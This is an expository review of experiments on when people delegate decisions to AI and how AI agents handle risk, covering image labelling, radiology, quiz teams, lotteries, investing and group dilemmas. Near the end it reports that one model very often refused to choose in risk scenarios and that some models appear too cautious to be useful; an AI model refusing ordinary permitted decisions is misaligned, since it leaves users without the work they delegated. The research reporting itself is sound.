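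Errors in these estimates can look like risk aversion. Suppose a correct booking is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. The traveller is right 75% of the time but believes she is right 85% of the time, and the agent is right 80% of the time. She makes the booking herself because she believes that has the higher expected payoff, but it yields 5 less on average than delegating. A researcher who knows the true rates may conclude that she dislikes risk or values control.

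The researcher could distinguish estimation errors from a general dislike of risk by giving her the true figures. If she then delegates, her estimates were the problem. Estimation errors can also make her wrongly delegate some trips and wrongly keep others. A general dislike of risk doesn't predict both mistakes if the agent is always the riskier performer.

### Knowing what one knows

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how well people split a job with an AI. Participants labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing each label from ten options. The AI was an image classifier that gave each possible label a score, roughly the estimated chance that the label was correct. In the first experiment, 449 online workers earned 5 cents for each correct answer.

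One group worked alone. A second group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could delegate any image to it without seeing its answer. In a third group, the AI delegated an image to the human whenever its best score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The people in this group labelled all 100 images, and the researchers later used only their answers for the images the AI would have delegated.

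| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Human who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to the human | 87.0% |
| Best possible split, chosen with hindsight | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, the pairs did better on average than either people or the AI alone, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because a correct answer paid 5 cents whether the person or the AI gave it.

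In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were of each answer, from 1 to 4. Some delegated as they liked. Others were advised to delegate every image unless their certainty was 4. The software applied that rule automatically for a third group.

| Group | Images delegated | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

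People tried to follow the rule, and explaining it more than doubled the share of images they delegated. Yet even when the rule was enforced, the results were no better than the AI's alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what one knows. Participants were more certain about the easier images among the 59 that at least 70% of people could label, but their certainty had no significant relation to difficulty among the 41 harder images, so they delegated these almost at random.

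Participants' certainty did predict their accuracy to some extent, however. When people in the free-choice group answered themselves, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The enforced rule should therefore have worked better than it did. If answers rated 4 were also right 87% of the time under that rule, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received. The rule may have fallen short because the AI struggled with the same images as people did. Another possible reason, which Fügener and colleagues raise, is that some participants claimed to be certain so that they could keep an image.

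Under the second explanation, some people were reluctant to give up control. The free-choice group also kept images that they got right less than half the time, although they knew that the AI was usually right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion doesn't explain the poor results. Their data rule out a stubborn refusal to use the AI, since people delegated far more once they knew a good rule, but people may still have mildly preferred to answer themselves.

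Feedback didn't help people delegate better. In 2021 Fügener and colleagues had 289 people do the image-labeling task, and about half of them saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. That group delegated 12.4% of images, and the others delegated 12.0%. Both groups got only about 54% of labels correct, when they could have reached 77% by delegating everything. At least half the participants in each group delegated no more than one or two images.

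The AI remained a good delegator when its own performance fell. With blurred images, the AI alone was right 54% of the time and people alone 48%. Delegating every image with a score below 50% to a human raised overall accuracy to about 63%. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), describes poor metaknowledge as unconscious, unlike a reluctance to use AI. If so, encouraging people to trust AI won't correct it.

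### Why good advice did not help radiologists

A person who sees the AI's answer before deciding has to judge how much it should change her mind, though she doesn't have to guess in advance who will be right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The AI was an image classifier, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, that gave a probability for each of several conditions.

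The radiologists read X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Some read the same cases in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings. They reported how likely each condition was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, which may sometimes be wrong.

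The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. So each side had information that the other lacked. Someone who correctly combined the radiologist's judgement with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

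Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI's prediction that a condition was absent was confident and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information shouldn't make decisions worse for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A radiologist should multiply her own odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the AI makes such a prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. If she has already examined the X-ray, the ratio should compare only patients who look the same to her. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this equation fitted the radiologists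 best:

log(reported odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(own odds).

Both weights would be 1 under Bayes' rule, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If she ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's, the AI's likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 6. With the estimated weights, she then reports a probability of 32%. But if the AI's prediction was based on the same faint shadow that had already brought her to 20%, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20%. She should even lower her estimate if the AI usually gives a score of 60% to patients who look like this to her.

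Underweighting the AI wastes information, but at least it moves her estimate in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap can move it in the wrong one, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this applied to 22.5% of readings. They measure error as the gap between the reported probability and the expert verdict, counted as 0 or 1:

| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
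|---|---|---|
| Revises in the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Revises in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Revises in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002, or almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether caution could explain this result and rejected that explanation. A radiologist who fears being sued over a missed disease might raise her estimate when the AI detects a problem but refuse to lower it when the AI doesn't. But radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

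Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to work out who should read each case. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the radiologists' own choices that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should generally decide the cases it predicts with high confidence, because it did better alone on those cases than radiologists did with its help.

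This recommendation depends on how people currently use the advice. If radiologists combined the AI's advice correctly with their own judgement, they should see it in many more cases. The participants received an introduction and 50 examples but no long training, and the AI was a 2019 model that read only images. Results also varied between radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Daniel Martin (2026) in which radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more, which fits Fügener and colleagues' emphasis on metaknowledge.

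### Quiz experts and their AI teammates

Advice helped much more in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On "bonus" questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from their two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

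| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is synergy, which pooled studies suggest is unusual. The question writers had tried to make synergy likely by exploiting different weaknesses in people and AI. The players also often knew when they were stuck. On about half the questions, they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Quiz answers may also be easier to recognise than to recall. A player who couldn't name a chemical element might know the right one when she saw it, but a radiologist can't check a prediction of 40% this way.

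Players missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other AI was right, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Like the radiologists, they may have treated agreement as independent confirmation when the same misleading clue had led both them and the AI to the wrong answer.

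The agents' confidence scores were little help to players, who were right 52% of the time when they relied on them to choose an answer. In one example, an agent was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine is carbon, while another was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen. An AI can delegate well only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. The image classifier's confidence did so at least on average. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it classified 77 of 100 images correctly.

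Other questions in the tournament let teams delegate the decision to answer. The first player to buzz could answer, and an AI could buzz and answer without its teammates' approval unless they had muted it. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team five points and barred all its members from answering that question again. One AI buzzed early with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Its teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

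Teams more often muted an AI too late than too early. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best one a team could have made if it had known in advance how the AI would perform. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, though the early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average in a 20-question game. Some delay is unavoidable, since a team has to see errors before it can learn from them. Eight of the nine teams still scored higher than they would have with their AIs left on, according to estimates that can't fully account for what the humans would have answered instead.

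### Learning too slowly

People revise their opinion of an AI slowly, even with immediate feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 US adults did three tasks of ten rounds each. The same simulated AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

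Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes given how firmly they held their initial beliefs. The researchers inferred that firmness by asking each participant how she would revise her belief after one correct or one incorrect answer, so participants changed their minds less than their own predictions implied.

Suppose the traveller initially believes that an agent is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get six bookings out of ten right. If it gets nine of the next ten right, Bayes' rule gives

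(6 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 75%.

If the traveller revises her estimate half as much, it reaches 67.5%. If she gets 70% of bookings right herself, she should now delegate, but she keeps the job because her estimate is below 70%. She seems to want a safety margin, but she is only learning slowly.

With a bad agent, the same slow learning makes her look reckless. If the agent gets three of the next ten bookings right, her estimate should fall to 45%, but she lowers it only to 52.5%. If she gets half of her own bookings right, she keeps delegating when she should stop. A researcher who tested only good agents could mistake her slow learning for caution.

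Participants also delegated less when they were more confident in themselves, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs about the AI. Both estimates therefore affected delegation, as they should, because people who misjudge their own ability can make the wrong decision even if their estimate of the AI's ability is perfect.

### When failure at one task affects another

Participants' beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. If a participant's estimate of the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task, her first estimate for the next was about three points higher. The researchers consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But the same AI did all three tasks, and a person who has never seen it plan a trip might reasonably treat its performance on grammar as weak evidence of its general ability.

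In a fairer test, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) gave 611 participants direct evidence about both tasks. Their paper, *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, examines "choice independence", which here means that a person who would delegate one task to an AI should still do so after learning that the AI is bad at another, provided its performance on the second task isn't evidence about its performance on the first. The idea comes from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which adding the same third gamble to two others shouldn't change which of them a person prefers.

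Participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops needed. They received a useful hint about one crop, which made it easier, and no hint about the other. Before the paid rounds, they saw 20 examples of the AI's predictions for each crop and made ten practice predictions with feedback. For the crops and groups compared below, the AI always made the best possible prediction. The only difference was how well it predicted the other crop:

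| Crop and type of random error | Delegated when the AI was good at both crops | Delegated when the AI was bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small and frequent | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small and frequent | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, large and rare | 71% | 82% |

All the differences except the one in the third row were statistically significant. The AI's failures elsewhere made people less willing to use it for the easy crop. This reluctance cost them roughly 40p if that round determined their bonus, because their own predictions were about six units less accurate than the AI's.

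In the second row, the AI's failures on one crop did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy crop, but they still delegated less. This suggests they were not simply inferring that an AI that fails at one crop is worse at the other. They trusted the AI less overall, and that general impression seems to have affected a decision for which they had better evidence.

The last row shows the opposite effect, which Erlei and colleagues did not expect. Perhaps the AI's predictions for the hard crop looked more impressive beside its failures on the easy one. The effect appeared with only one type of random error, so it is weak evidence that failures can encourage delegation. Predicting one crop was also very similar to predicting the other, and people may judge the AI's ability on each task more separately when the tasks have less in common.

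Spillovers of this kind matter more when an AI's ability varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, have estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of each task and would succeed at 60% of either kind herself. If she delegates only the monitoring, the overall success rate is 69.5%. It falls to 60% if the agent's failures on serving code lead her to stop using it, and to 52% if its success at monitoring persuades her to delegate everything.

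She could avoid both mistakes if the software displayed the agent's success rate for each kind of task. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a study in which participants see how the AI's accuracy varies with a feature of the case before they decide whether to delegate it. The researcher would still have to know her own success rate. If she believed she could complete 85% of the monitoring tasks herself, she would keep them even after seeing the agent's 79% success rate.

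## Whose attitude to risk the AI applies

An agent that knows all the odds still needs an attitude to risk when the task itself is a gamble. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the traveller will have to change the date of her trip. A flexible ticket costs 450. A non-refundable ticket costs 380, but she would have to spend another 500 if the date changed, so its average cost is

380 + 0.1 × 500 = 430.

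A risk-neutral traveller would want the agent to buy the non-refundable ticket, but a risk-averse one might pay 20 more on average to avoid a 10% chance of paying 880.

The agent could minimise the average cost, regardless of how she feels about risk. It could also copy the choices she made on earlier trips, or follow written instructions such as "don't gamble with my money". If she types only "book me a flight", the decision depends on the tendencies the underlying language model acquired in training.

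### Copying choices or following instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI learns more about people's attitudes to risk from their choices or from their instructions. They had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard because the lotteries had similar average payoffs or many possible outcomes, and six tested for a well-known kind of inconsistency. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote.

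Afterwards, subjects made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices. Their bonus could depend on their own decisions or an agent's, so they had reason to take both the lotteries and the instructions seriously. All the agents in the main comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5:

| What the agent knew about the subject | Later choices it matched |
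|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Instructions written by the subject | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The subjects' choices guided the agent better than their written instructions did, but only by about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the 71% that the agent achieved with written instructions, if they came from hard pairs or from pairs that tested for inconsistency. Easy pairs reveal little about a person because nearly everyone answers them the same way. A standard economic model, fitted to each subject's 13 choices, matched 75% of later choices, so the language model was not unusually good at inferring people's preferences.

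The instructions that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices themselves, so text can carry nearly as much information as choices do. The subjects left a lot out of their own instructions, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. However, when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

The scoring also favours agents that copy choices. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payoff" and later takes a sure amount on impulse. An agent that follows her instructions gets no credit for that pair, even if it did what she would want on reflection. A match rate measures how well an agent predicts a person's behaviour, which can differ from how well it serves her.

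Subjects also had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most subjects picked the agent that they believed was at least as good, so those who picked the worse one mostly did so because they misjudged which was better. Those who chose the agent given their instructions thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Asking users whether they would rather have an agent learn from their behaviour or follow their instructions is therefore a poor way to find out which works better for them.

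An agent could use both the choices and the instructions, but it would still have to settle conflicts between them. The two agents' predictions differed in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, when given both sources, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Two people with identical records and instructions could therefore end up with different lotteries because they use different models.

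### Attitudes that are hard to put into words

The pairs that tested for inconsistency are based on a problem the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. For example, a person might choose first between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is a quarter as large.

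If winning nothing has a satisfaction score of zero, someone who takes the sure $30 under expected utility theory must have

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40),

so she should also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people take the sure $30 in the first choice but the 20% chance of $40 in the second. No utility function for money can explain both choices, however risk-averse the person is.

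About three-quarters of Ellis and Huang's subjects made at least one of four possible reversals of this general kind. Those who made more reversals were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Each extra reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well for subjects who made no reversals, but for those who made all four, the agent with the choices did better by an estimated seven points or so.

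One possible explanation is that these subjects had more to describe. A person who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how quickly extra money loses its value to her. The choices of someone drawn to certainty also depend on how she weighs probabilities, which few people could explain in a short paragraph. Carelessness might also explain part of the pattern, since an inattentive subject could both reverse her choices by accident and write poor instructions.

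### The model's own habit

Without choices or instructions to go on, an agent relies on the model's default attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In the basic test, a model chooses between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the model's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount at which it switched from the gamble.

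The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. If it takes the sure 10, its score is estimated as the midpoint between 9 and 10, so a score of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that score over time: GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The smaller models moved less steadily, but those in the GPT-5.6 generation were also close to risk-neutral.

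Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are just better at calculating the average payoff and more inclined to choose by it. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. If they are right, a model's risk neutrality on lotteries is weak evidence of how it will behave in tasks without clear odds and payoffs.

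Calculation would also explain why most of the newest models give such steady answers. The researchers tested four of them with dozens of rewordings and format changes, and three hardly varied. Claude Opus 5 varied more. When the researchers repeated the same question, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately shifted it by 1.46 tokens. Higher scores on these measures mean more variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as "substantially more stable" than the rest.

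Some models also become more cautious when they choose for a human. The researchers asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI, in each case estimating what that party would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents for six of them:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
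| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Caution is a reasonable guess about an unknown person, since many people are risk-averse. But a risk-neutral user of Opus 5 or Kimi K3 would get a sure 8 tokens when she would have preferred a gamble worth 10 on average, and a risk-averse user of GPT-5.6 Sol would get a gamble she would have given up tokens to avoid. Neither user would necessarily notice, because a single outcome doesn't reveal the attitude to risk behind the choice.

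Some models also become more risk-averse as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average payoff, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Over the same range, that share rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

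If extra money matters less to people the more they have, they should become more cautious as the stakes rise. Suppose a person has $100,000 and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth. She would give up practically nothing to avoid an even chance of $5 or $15, but about 13% of the average payoff to avoid an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices are fairly close to hers. Sonnet 5's caution over $10 is much harder to justify, for the reasons Rabin gave about people. A firm that tests an agent with small sums before trusting it with large ones should expect the agent's attitude to risk to change.

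More realistic stories made Opus 5 more cautious. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 scenarios, while most other models usually chose the higher average. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund had to choose between a guaranteed return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. In a sample answer, Opus 5 acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average return but chose a guaranteed 6%, explaining that the fund owed fixed pensions to people who couldn't easily absorb a shortfall. That is a sensible reason for caution that comparing average returns would miss, although the reasons a model gives may not be the real cause of its choice.

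A model can make a cautious choice without disliking risk. In another scenario, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. A model that doesn't treat more autonomy as better gives up nothing by turning down the gamble's higher average. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on the payoff.

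Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, was even more cautious and very often refused to choose. When a model refuses, the user still has to make the decision she wanted to delegate. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the leading models may be moving towards two extremes, with some maximising the average payoff whatever the context and others too cautious to be useful. But all their gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how models treat a very small chance of a very large loss.

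### What investors want from a delegate

People most often delegate risky decisions when they invest, and they don't consistently prefer to delegate to humans. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, review experiments with mixed results. Investors in one were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, while those in another showed no strong preference. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders also delegated more readily to an algorithm. But borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had delegated the decision, particularly to an algorithm, because they felt that the lender had made little effort. An investor who considers only how well an algorithm chooses could overlook this effect on repayment.

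Many people don't seem to want an algorithm that copies their preferences. In the lottery experiment described earlier, by Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a researcher from TWI Kreuzlingen, more people delegated to an algorithm that maximised the average payoff than to one that inferred their preferences from earlier choices. People mostly stuck with their first decision about whether to delegate, and the researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause of the difference. So the preference seems to have come more from how the algorithms were described than from their results.

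Another sign comes from an experiment discussed in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026), in which investors asked a delegate to take more risk than they thought they had taken themselves. Perhaps they saw their own caution as a weakness that a delegate could correct. If so, an agent that copied their choices would repeat the caution they wanted to correct.

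Freer and colleagues ran experiments with 789 people in the UK, who could pay to have an earlier participant's choice of lottery replace their own. They chose from a panel of five people, each labelled as having a low, medium or high tolerance for risk, which made a match easy to find. Their own attitudes to risk did not correlate with the risk tolerance of the people they chose. The panel members were ordinary participants rather than finance professionals.

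When investors could see the panel members' earnings but not the quality of their decisions, over 90% of those who delegated chose one of the two highest earners, whose success was mostly luck. When earnings were hidden, the cautious panel member's share of the choices roughly doubled. A firm that wants clients to choose a suitable level of risk might therefore do better to omit recent returns from the page where clients make that choice.

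Human professionals also find it difficult to match a client's attitude to risk. Freer and colleagues cite Stefan and others (2022), who found that finance professionals generally took account of how much risk their clients wanted, but that the portfolios they built for clients who had asked for different levels overlapped considerably. "Medium risk" may mean one thing to the client and another to the adviser. A program can at least apply the same definition to every client.

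Lambrecht and colleagues tested a robo-adviser, a program that recommends or manages investments, which they had tuned to each user's attitude to risk. They measured UK adults' attitudes and then gave each person £50 in experimental money to manage over ten weeks. One group invested alone, and a second received advice from the robo-adviser. For a third group, the robo-adviser carried out its recommendations unless the investor overruled it.

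The third group did best, with members almost £7.50 better off in certainty equivalents than people who invested alone. By the final week, about 38% of those investing alone held only a safe, cash-like asset, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose robo-adviser acted by default. The prospect of help didn't draw more people into the market, since almost 80% of those invited took part in every group.

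These gains depend on the measure of risk attitude. The robo-adviser's portfolio is by construction the best one for the attitude measured at the start, so the experiment can't show whether that attitude was the right one to use. It does show that behaviour can be a misleading guide to risk attitude. An agent that learned only from the people who had drifted into cash would have inferred extreme caution, when much of the drift probably came from inertia or the difficulty of the task.

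Even when investors keep the final decision, the source of the advice can change how much risk they take. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank whose customers could invest in personal loans. After making initial decisions, customers received advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say on what to recommend. Customers followed the banker's advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier loans.

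The bankers' involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers who followed it more closely were better off. But customers followed the joint advice no more closely than the same advice labelled as coming from a human alone, so they probably weren't following it because they believed bankers and AI do better together. A further online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the human. That trust could also lead customers to take risks that don't suit them if the banker's advice is bad.

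### Should an agent adopt its user's attitude?

The case for applying the user's attitude to risk is that the user bears the consequences. No fact about airline tickets determines whether avoiding the chance of an extra bill of 500 is worth 20, so the answer should come from the person who will pay. Mikaelson and colleagues, citing Clatterbuck and others (2024), say that agents are best aligned with users when they adopt the attitudes to risk that best fulfil the users' goals. This differs slightly from copying the user, whose habits may not serve her goals.

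Copying a person's attitude to risk works badly when their choices are inconsistent. Someone who makes Allais-type reversals gives the agent evidence of two attitudes, and an agent that imitates both will reproduce the contradiction. *Human Bias in Algorithm Design* (2023) makes the related objection that algorithms which learn from behaviour fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions.

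For example, suppose the traveller always pays 10 to insure against a 5% chance of losing 100. The insurance costs twice the average loss, but each purchase feels sensible to her. An agent that copies this choice on 100 trips spends 1,000 on insurance to avoid an average total loss of 500. If the losses are independent, going without insurance would cost more than 1,000 only about 1% of the time. The traveller might well prefer to go uninsured if she saw all the trips together, and an agent that handles them all is well placed to show her the combined figures.

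The agent should not always maximise expected value, because the calculation needs a value for every outcome and the price of a ticket doesn't include the value of attending a wedding. An agent that considers only money will accept a tight connection to save 30 on the fare, however much the traveller would regret missing the ceremony. If she rejects that flight, she may look risk-averse, but she could be counting a loss that the agent left out.

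A better approach might be to ask the user to make a few difficult choices, have the model write down the attitude to risk those choices suggest, and let her correct it. The traveller could delete "always buys insurance" if she considers it a bad habit. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that two well-chosen questions can work as well as the average person's written instructions, and that a good model can turn choices into text without losing much. But they didn't test whether people can recognise an accurate description of their own attitude, and their subjects chose agents poorly, which is a reason to doubt it.

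A user's attitude to risk also has less authority when other people share the risk. She may gamble with her own savings, but her willingness to take risks doesn't entitle her agent to skip security checks on a system that her colleagues use.

An agent's developer faces a different gamble from each individual user. Suppose the agent can save each user $10 a year by accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss. The average gain is $5, but a risk-averse user could reasonably refuse. If ten million users accept and their losses are independent, about 1,000 of them will lose $50,000 each, but users as a group are almost certain to gain about $50 million overall. A developer that considers only the total would want its agents to take the risk.

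The developer should be far more cautious if a single flaw in the model would cause all the losses at once. There is then a 1 in 10,000 chance that ten million people lose $500 billion between them, which no developer could repay. Each user's odds are the same in both cases, so an agent that considers only its user's attitude to risk would treat the two cases alike.

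## Delegation when a group shares the risk

When several people share a risk, one person's decision to delegate changes what the others can earn. Suppose the traveller and five relatives want to rent a house for the wedding weekend, and the owner will let it to someone else unless they pay the full deposit by Friday. All six may lose the house if the traveller's agent pays too little, but her relatives can pay less if it pays more than her share. To work out how much it should pay, she has to guess what the others will do, and they have to make the same guess about her.

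Delegating may also change how the others behave. A relative who knows that the traveller's agent will pay exactly one sixth has no reason to hold out for more, and one who dislikes dealing with agents may contribute less. Experiments in which people delegate only their own affairs can't reveal either effect.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Researchers study such situations with a game called the collective-risk dilemma. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a version with six players, who each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose what they have left.

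If everyone pays 2 in every round, the group reaches exactly 6 × 10 × 2 = 120 and each player keeps 20. If one player pays nothing while the other five pay their share, the account stops at 100 and her expected payoff is 0.1 × 40 = 4. She therefore does better by paying her share, even if she is selfish and risk-neutral. But if she expects the others to reach 120 without her, she does best by paying nothing and keeping 40. Paying nothing is also best if she expects them to fall too far short for her to make up the difference. A group can therefore fail even though all its members would have preferred to pay their share and succeed.

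Ninety participants, mostly university students, chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. Three of the agents paid 0, 2 and 4 respectively in every round. A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had paid 10 or less between them in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had paid 10 or more. Another 48 participants programmed an agent themselves by setting its first payment, a threshold, and what it should pay when the others' payments were above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started. A further 48 people played in mixed groups of three humans and three agents. These agents came from successful groups in the programming treatment.

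| Players | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 86.7% |
| Agents programmed by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three humans and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Groups that delegated succeeded more often, but the samples are small. Of the 23 groups that used only agents, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 human groups. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the two sets of participants may have differed in other ways.

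### Commitment and its costs

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices, which tie people to a plan they made in advance. Someone who plays without an agent may pay 2 at first, see that another player has paid nothing, and then stop because she is angry or afraid of being exploited. An agent keeps following the rule its owner chose before anyone had provoked her. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), reports that most participants said they had tried to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own gain.

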